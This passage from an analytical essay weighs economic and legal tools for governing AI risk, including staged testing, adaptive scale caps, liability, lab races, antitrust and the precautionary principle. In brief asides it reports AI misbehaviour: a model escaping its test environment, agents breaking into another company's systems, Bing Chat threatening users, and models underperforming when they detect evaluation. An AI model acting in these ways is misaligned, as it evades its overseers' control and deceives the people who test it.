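Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful system would also cause damage of 4, and that the probability of harm is 28%. The expected value of full adoption in the first period is 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12, so a planner who ignored learning would reject it. But if society can drop a harmful system, it has a 72% chance of finding AI harmless and keeping it for the second period. If benefits in that period count for 0.9 of their value, this adds 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. The total is 0.53, so society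 should adopt AI everywhere at once.

Writing b for the benefit, d for the damage and β for the discount factor, full adoption is best as long as the probability of harm is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). That is 39% in the example, against 25% for a planner who ignores learning. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus.)

If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to weigh what it could learn from using the technology against the risk of being unable to abandon it. The chance to learn by doing leads a pessimistic planner to adopt more in the first period and an optimistic one to adopt less. With the same numbers, the best level of adoption in the first period is about 42%, while a planner with no prospect of learning would choose zero. If the probability of harm were only 20%, a planner with no prospect of learning would adopt fully, but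 the chance to learn would reduce the best level to about 69%.

Gans argues that laboratory tests identify direct effects better than effects that depend on how people respond. For example, a test might show that generative AI makes student assessment harder, but miss the new ways of learning it offers over the longer term. This is a good reason to allow such tools in schools before anyone has proved them safe. His conclusion holds only if society can notice, survive and stop the harm, and he is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the first serious accident could kill millions of people, discovering the danger through use would be unacceptable, however quickly governments reacted.

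Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta testing, a middle option between full release and no release in which a developer first gives a system to a limited number of users. The chance of learning something useful rises with the number of users, but at a decreasing rate. In one version of their formula, where a million users would reveal the harms with certainty, a test on 10,000 would have a 32% chance of doing so. Harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test provides much of the information while causing only a small share of the harm.

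Developers in this model run such tests when they are worried enough, but they release too widely because they bear little of the harm to others and are more optimistic than the public. If everyone held the same beliefs, a tax equal to the harm that occurred would solve the problem. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases the product anyway. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance and set it higher for optimists, but then developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

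Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first either allows the release or orders a test on a limited group, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes for this to work. They write that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would deliberately restrict a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as exactly this type of test.

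Their proposal suits products whose harm rises with the number of users, such as a system that spreads false information. It is less suitable for a model that one person could use to make a biological weapon, because that person might be among the testers. Testing before any release also carries risk, as shown in the summer of 2026 when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume for most of their analysis that a developer can withdraw its product, so the second stage would be useless for a model whose weights were already public.

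### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator does not know whether the dangers of a new AI system will emerge through use or only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both possibilities. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which can mean training a larger AI model or serving more users, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up and waiting both reveal information, but scaling up could lock in a harmful technology, while waiting postpones the benefits.

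The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator about the technology, and perhaps much more. It cares less than society about the harm, or gains more than its share from success, but the regulator cannot tell by how much. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the knowledge and motives the firm might have.

The proposed policy caps the scale of the technology and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself using only public information. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. For example, a regulator might allow a service 10,000 users in the first year and a million in the second, but keep the cap at 10,000 if serious problems appeared.

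A firm with no private information expands up to the cap, which gives society the result the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below the cap must have a reason, such as having private evidence of danger or expecting some soon. Since the firm is more eager than society to expand, caution that makes sense for the firm also makes sense for society. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would under its own plan, and possibly better.

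Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, this policy is the only one that offers the same guarantee and gives a regulator no reason to abandon it partway through. A company that expects a government to give in later has less reason to respect the limit now.

The drawback of the guarantee is that a firm with good private evidence that its product is safe still has to wait until the public evidence catches up. This drawback would be worse if a rival abroad ignored the cap, but the model doesn't include such a rival.

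The proof also does not determine the right speed, because the cap depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger. Two regulators following the theorem would set very different limits if they disagreed about the probability of disaster. A law limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow would also need a reliable way to measure them.

### Promising both safety and speed

In most of these models, delay is useful because it gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Researchers can also use that time to make it less dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise enough time for that work without letting a rival get ahead.

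Gan considers two promises a government could make. The first, a risk ceiling, limits the chance in any month that humans permanently lose control of AI. The second, a development deadline, limits how late each new level of capability may arrive. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would take to catch up with the leading developers if those developers stopped work. A government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

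Most of the numbers in his example come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the example, AI without regulation takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

If nobody did any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months, even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as he assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

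Gan then describes a plan that can keep them. The laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for the first year, then follows its original model development schedule one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to more safety research.

The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two and a half years, which amounts to 13% of the total value over five years. Few companies would adopt such a plan voluntarily. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%.

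Slowing development can increase the risk of catastrophe. In the example, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting a laboratory's capability research so that development takes a year longer raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends more time running dangerous models. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need some evidence that safety research would make progress in the extra time.

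The 75% figure is far above most estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5% and 10%. Using a lower figure would not change the productivity thresholds, because he adjusts the ceiling to match. A more serious weakness is that Gan treats the rival only as a fixed deadline, although a rival might speed up or slow down in response. He leaves races between laboratories and agreements between countries to companion papers. He also assumes that laboratories obey the rule and that assessors can measure a monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet do reliably.

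### The option value of waiting to regulate

Opponents of early regulation can also appeal to option value. If a law proves unnecessary, a company cannot recover what it spent redesigning products to comply, and repeal does not bring back products that nobody developed. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Officials and companies that have adapted to a rule may also resist its removal, so regulation can become entrenched like the technologies it governs.

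The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy. Governments cannot recover what they spend on controlling emissions, which is a reason to wait for better science, but they may not be able to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. Whether they should wait depends on how large the spending and the warming would be.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI product is harmful, in which case it causes $30 billion of harm in each of two periods. A law that prevents the harm costs $10 billion to introduce, none of it recoverable. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $60 billion = $12 billion, and legislating now costs $10 billion. Waiting to see whether harm appears in the first period, and legislating only if it does, has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($30 billion + $10 billion) = $8 billion, so the government should wait.

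But if the government can't stop the harm once it begins, waiting costs $12 billion and the early law is the better choice. The result is the same if the harm is reversible but the legislature needs the whole second period to pass a law, because the harm continues in the meantime. Passing a law can take years, and the EU took about three to adopt its AI Act.

Some rules are harder to undo than others. A duty to report accidents costs companies relatively little, and a legislature can repeal it without much loss. An approval system requires a new agency and may drive small firms out of the market for good. A long halt to development could give another country a permanent lead. There is therefore little reason to wait before requiring accident reports, and much more reason to wait before halting development.

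Waiting is also worth little unless new information arrives in the meantime, and some early rules help produce that information. Gans, who is generally sceptical of delay, suggests that governments look for ways to make laboratory tests more precise. The two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues propose requires a regulator that can already order a limited test. A government that passes its first law after a product has reached millions of users can no longer use that test to limit the initial harm.

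## Why lawsuits and competition may not prevent the harm

In most of these economic models, companies adopt a dangerous technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. Liability is an old remedy. If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company has a reason to prevent it, and the government may not need to write special rules for AI in advance. Competition could also encourage care if customers avoided unsafe products.

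### How liability works in theory

Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost its victims $100 million, and the developer can reduce the chance to 5% by spending $3 million. If the developer would have to compensate the victims, this precaution would lower its expected payments by $5 million, so the developer would take it. Spending another $3 million would reduce the chance only to 4% and lower expected payments by $1 million, so the developer would stop there, which is also the best result for society.

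*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives a general model of how liability affects a company's spending on care. If a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm h, then the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it chooses the x that minimizes this total. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the level of care that minimizes the total, the company meets that standard and owes nothing for accidents that still happen.

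Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. But negligence is harder to apply, because a court has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. It also does little to limit how often a company takes a risk. A careful AI developer would pay for its precautions but not for the remaining accidents, so it might train and release too many models. Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that is hard to include in a negligence standard.

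Customers can sometimes discipline a company without going to court. If they know how risky a product is, they will pay less for it. For example, a business can cancel its subscription to a coding agent that deletes files. People who aren't customers can't put this pressure on the company, and they would be most of the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

### Shavell's four conditions

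A government can use liability, safety regulation or both. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the AI developer, which is usually an advantage over regulation because the developer knows more than any official about its models and the cost of making them safer. This advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because the developer may not know their probability either. A regulator that receives incident reports from every company might notice a pattern that no single company can see.

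Whether a company could pay for the harm it causes is one reason to prefer liability for ordinary harms and regulation for catastrophes. A large AI company can compensate people whom its hiring software rejected unfairly, but no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.

Victims are more likely to sue when they can easily trace the harm. Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, so it could have sued. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. If a criminal removes the safeguards from a published model and uses it in an attack, the victims may be unable to find the criminal or prove that the developer was responsible.

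Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If only one harm in four leads to a payment, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive. Shavell's formula is h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability that the company has to pay. The correction fails if the company can't afford the larger sum.

Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts do nothing until harm occurs, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) makes the same point about very unlikely events. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. The saving from relying on liability may also be small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a few developers to oversee.

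These conditions suggest different policies for different AI harms. Liability is much better suited to a customer-service system that gives a shopper the wrong price than to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Shavell likewise thought that liability should mainly control typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also needed direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that using both is often best, because regulators know too little to set perfect rules, and companies that might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt take too little care.

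### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose an AI company has $50 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The company could eliminate the risk for $2 billion a year, which would leave society $8 billion a year better off.

The company cannot lose more than the $50 billion it owns, so its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $0.5 billion a year. The precaution would cost $2 billion and save the company at most $0.5 billion, so the company doesn't buy it. Even a court that always held the company responsible would not change this. The company would need assets of at least $200 billion for the precaution to be worth buying.

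Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Such a company has too little reason to limit the size of a disaster. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion would be worth $5 billion a year to society but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt in either case. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this argument in Noema, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

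The problem is less severe for Google, which has a large, profitable business to protect, than for a startup with few assets. A liability system could therefore leave the riskiest projects to the companies with the fewest assets.

### Proposals to reform liability

Weil (2024) nevertheless argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way of governing AI. He rejects three other researchers' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he faults current US law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for seldom allowing courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation.

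In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, so that victims would no longer have to show what a developer should have done differently. He compares developing frontier AI with blasting dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which people are liable however careful they are. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to train fewer dangerous models, but a bankrupt company would still be unable to pay its victims in full.

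In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse, so that companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe can bankrupt them.

In the example above, suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million in harm, and that the $2 billion precaution prevents both. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accident adds only $10 million to the company's expected annual loss. If the court also awarded $20 billion in punitive damages, the expected loss would rise by $2 billion, to about $2.5 billion, and the company would buy the precaution.

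Punitive damages cannot exceed what the company owns either. Even if a court took all $50 billion after a smaller accident, the company's expected loss would be about $5.5 billion a year, well below the expected harm of $10 billion. The company would still refuse a $7 billion precaution that society would want. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times.

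Companies could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If a $0.3 billion software patch stopped only the smaller accidents, the company would choose it over the $2 billion precaution. Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate small accidents that serve as warnings. He would therefore base the damages largely on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the catastrophic risk, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. A court would then have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, which is as hard for judges as for regulators. If the first accident is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages.

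Weil also supports compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he was to propose increasing the required coverage with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to insure itself for $250 billion, a fair premium would be $2.5 billion a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so the company would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check how careful the company is. If it can't, it charges careful and careless companies the same, and full insurance removes much of the reason to be careful. Insurers also have limited funds and little accident data for calculating the premium for a catastrophe.

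A company would have to buy this insurance before any harm occurred, perhaps before training or releasing a model. Compulsory insurance is therefore a proactive rule, even though it is meant to make later lawsuits effective. The government would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much cover they require, probably by testing models.

### What stronger liability would cost

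Liability can discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability rather than a new approval rule. Leaving AI to the courts would therefore not necessarily protect innovation. But the fall in patents does not show how many of the lost inventions would have been safe or useful.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that judges' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. They propose that regulators set safety standards in advance, and that in some cases companies that meet them be immune from lawsuits. This would give developers more certainty, but victims would lose their claims if the regulator set the standard too low.

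Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to liability. In his model, researchers can develop two versions of a technology, and nobody knows which is harmful until people use them. A ban might stop a harmless version, or one that would improve enough to be worth using despite its harm. Liability makes companies count the expected harm but lets them continue when the benefits are larger, so it works better than advance restrictions in many of the cases he studies. But in the main version of the model, the harm is never greater than the output of a technology that has advanced twice. So the result is more relevant to faulty business software than to a disaster whose damage is many times what the developer is worth.

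### The race between developers

Even developers that fear a disaster may hesitate to slow down alone. Two companies, A and B, can each develop AI at full speed or spend more time on safety. The table shows invented payoffs in billions of dollars, after allowing for the risk of an accident. A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

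If company B slows down, company A earns $10 billion by slowing down and $8 billion by racing, so it slows down too. If B races, A earns nothing by slowing down and $4 billion by racing, so it races. B faces the same choice. Both companies prefer to slow down together, but they can remain in a race that leaves each of them $6 billion worse off.

Company A slows down only if it is confident enough that Company B will too. If p is the probability that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 10p from slowing down and 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. It is harder to be that confident with more companies. If one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the probability that they all do is 73% with three rivals but 66% with four, just below two-thirds.

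Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher game. In that game, A would earn more by racing even if B slowed down, for example 12 instead of 8, so each company would break any agreement that nobody enforced.

The two games call for different policies. In the game shown in the table, outside inspectors who confirmed that B had slowed down could be enough to persuade A to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would have to change the payoffs. A $5 billion fine for racing would reduce the payoffs from racing from 12 to 7 and from 4 to −1, so slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

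Public statements are not enough to tell which game AI companies are playing, because a company in either game would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Staff who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026 described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a commercial "race to the bottom".

Companies sometimes act alone. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators ongoing access to its work without waiting for its rivals. Such steps probably hurt a company much less than a long slowdown would.

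Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. He does not consider that influence sufficient, and in the same essay he proposes a law with speed limits on AI development.

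### Whether companies can agree among themselves

The companies could try to agree to slow down without a new law, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Customers lose if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, just as they do if rivals agree to raise prices.

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They argue that slower development would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in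 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they cite the July statement as evidence of earlier coordination.

The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and executives can express similar views without making one. Even so, the case shows the legal risk of a voluntary slowdown. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to companies deciding to do so together. In the game above, both companies keep racing because they decide separately.

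Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start working on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The disagreement is partly about the kind of cooperation involved, since sharing a method for testing models does little to restrict competition, while agreeing to delay new models restricts it directly.

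Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for antitrust exemptions as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

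Critics outside the administration had similar concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous, but objected that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserved every company's position would suit the leader best. This is a good reason not to let the companies choose its terms, though it does not make the danger any less real.

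The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies needed an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can review a proposed agreement and say in advance whether they would challenge it. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A third opposed an exemption, preferring advance regulation of AI.

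Regulation would avoid much of the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. A law can also impose penalties and cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

### Rivals abroad

A national law might only move the race to another country. If the United States made companies A and B slow down, a Chinese company C could continue at full speed. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that outcome, partly because Chinese models with published weights are catching up. The United States could apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, but it could not easily control what they train or sell elsewhere.

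This objection is stronger against rules that cause longer delays. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones, a testing requirement that delayed every American release by one month would leave them five months ahead. A two-year halt would put them far behind unless China also stopped.

Amodei accepts much of the objection. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Under such an agreement, each government would have to trust that the other's laboratories had slowed down, which is harder to check than compliance at home. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller measure than a joint limit on development.

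The objection also applies to the alternatives. A voluntary agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and stronger liability in American courts would raise costs mainly for companies with assets or customers in the United States.

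## How much evidence should be required before acting

Lawsuits and voluntary agreements may fail to prevent some harms, but that justifies early rules only if the harms are likely or serious enough. The evidence for many AI risks is incomplete, so governments have to decide how much they need before they legislate.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of its effects. A government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If it waits for conclusive proof, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. In July 2026 a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), described the same dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable".

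More testing before release will not always provide the missing evidence. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

The Collingridge dilemma arises partly because an entrenched technology is hard to change, but the evidence dilemma can arise even when change is easy. For example, a company could withdraw one of those warm chatbots in an afternoon, but it has to discover the problem first.

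How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it plans to do. Suppose an AI product might cause $10 billion of harm. An approval system would cost $3 billion and prevent 60% of the harm, or $6 billion, so it is worth adopting if the probability of harm is above 50%. A duty to report accidents would prevent 2% of the harm, or $200 million, but cost $10 million, so it is worth adopting if the probability is above 5%.

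In general, a rule that costs C and prevents a share s of a harm H is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is greater than C/(sH). This test leaves out the value of waiting for more information. It also requires an estimate of the probability, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred for a harm that has never happened.

### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They can still decide that a measure costs too much.

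In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and does not mention cost. It says precautionary measures "should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

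Under the Rio wording, a government could not refuse to require safety tests merely because no AI model has yet caused a pandemic. The Wingspread wording would require developers to prove that their models were safe. No developer could do that now because, as Bengio and colleagues note, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviour. Applying the Wingspread wording literally to frontier models would therefore amount to banning them.

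The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system that reads cancer scans would face this problem. If the regulator allows it, the system might miss tumours that a doctor would have found, but if the regulator blocks it, patients might die of tumours that only the system would have found. Both choices threaten health and neither is proven safe, so the principle prohibits both. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they focus on the more vivid risk and overlook the other.

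One reply is that the burden of proof falls only on people who introduce something new. This avoids the contradiction, but it assumes that deaths from an old technology matter less than deaths from a new one. The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better answer, a consistency requirement under which the harms a precaution might cause are judged by the same standard of evidence as the harm it is meant to prevent. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify halting AI development, then a mere possibility that the halt would cause a catastrophe is enough to reject the halt. A one-month testing requirement would meet this standard much more easily than a permanent halt.

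Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, limits the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would give up little they care about to avoid it. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI, since supporters expect large medical and economic benefits. A short delay meets it more easily because it gives up only a small part of those benefits. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown.

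The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defends precaution more broadly, and attributes the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. That may explain some of the resistance, but it does not answer Sunstein's objection, which is about logic and does not depend on who makes it.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

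In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the more careful argument that year that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". That fits the calculation above, in which justifying the costly approval system took ten times the probability of harm that justifying the reporting duty did. The researchers also called for research on risks and for incident reporting.

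Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof would lead governments to neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind its behaviour.

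Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily detect hostile statements about a demographic group and train a model to avoid them, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is harder to detect. A long run of success can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

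They also point to researchers' financial ties to industry. Most computer science professors in one survey of academic careers had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the essay did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the essay's argument wrong. The two camps also overlap, since Dawn Song co-wrote both that essay and *Managing extreme AI risks*, which called for much stronger rules.

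Evidence can also be biased toward overstating risk. A company might publicise an alarming test result to show how powerful its model is, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test in which nothing happened. Casper and colleagues therefore give a good reason to distrust the published record, but no reason to assume that the true risks are larger than reported.

Selective disclosure matters because a lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone would probably have found and published the evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If the developer would report such a flaw 90% of the time, then by Bayes's rule, hearing nothing should lower the official's estimate to 4%. If the developer would report it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 26%.

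### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. For AI, banning the publication of a model's weights would be substantive, while requiring developers to register the model with the government would be a process rule.

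Ignorance is a reason to delay a ban but a reason to impose a registration or reporting duty. A legislature that does not know which activity is dangerous, or what people would lose without it, may ban the wrong thing. It can require registration or reporting without knowing which risk is most serious, and the duty supplies some of the missing information. In the example above, such a duty would make a developer's silence more informative.

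Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including registration, incident reports, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, records of computing power, documented shutdown procedures and whistleblower protection. Several countries have since written some of these into law.

Most of the goals depend on written records, which companies can have a reason to avoid. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about describing a product's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer could show it to a jury. Ford, for example, lost *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) partly because of such records. A company that investigates its product thoroughly can therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. If every developer has to keep records, and courts can compare them, the careless company loses this advantage.

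### Whether process rules have little downside

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of requiring registration for models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That argument is persuasive for registration but much less so for outside risk assessments, which they also list. They reply to complaints about the burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding items. This shows only that the largest companies can afford them.

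The distinction also depends on how a legislature writes the rule. A rule that requires a developer to commission and publish an outside assessment governs process. The same requirement could delay products for months if the developer may not release its model until the assessment is finished and there are only a few qualified assessors. If an assessor can fail the model, the rule creates an approval system.

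Required tests may also give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. A favourable report on such a model may leave an official less careful than having no report at all.

Reports are also useless unless the regulator has enough staff to read them and act on them, even if the rule costs little. If the reporting duty in the earlier example prevented only 0.2% of the harm instead of 2%, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were above 50%, the same threshold as for the approval system.

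Some critics fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information these rules produce persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about the products it uses. This is a good answer if the reports are accurate and people interpret them well, but a frightening, unrepresentative incident could still lead to a bad law.

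Incident reports, like lawsuits, come too late if the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe. Process rules are a good first step for most AI risks, but a government that adopts them must still decide whether to also restrict the most dangerous models in advance.

### Evidence other than observed harm

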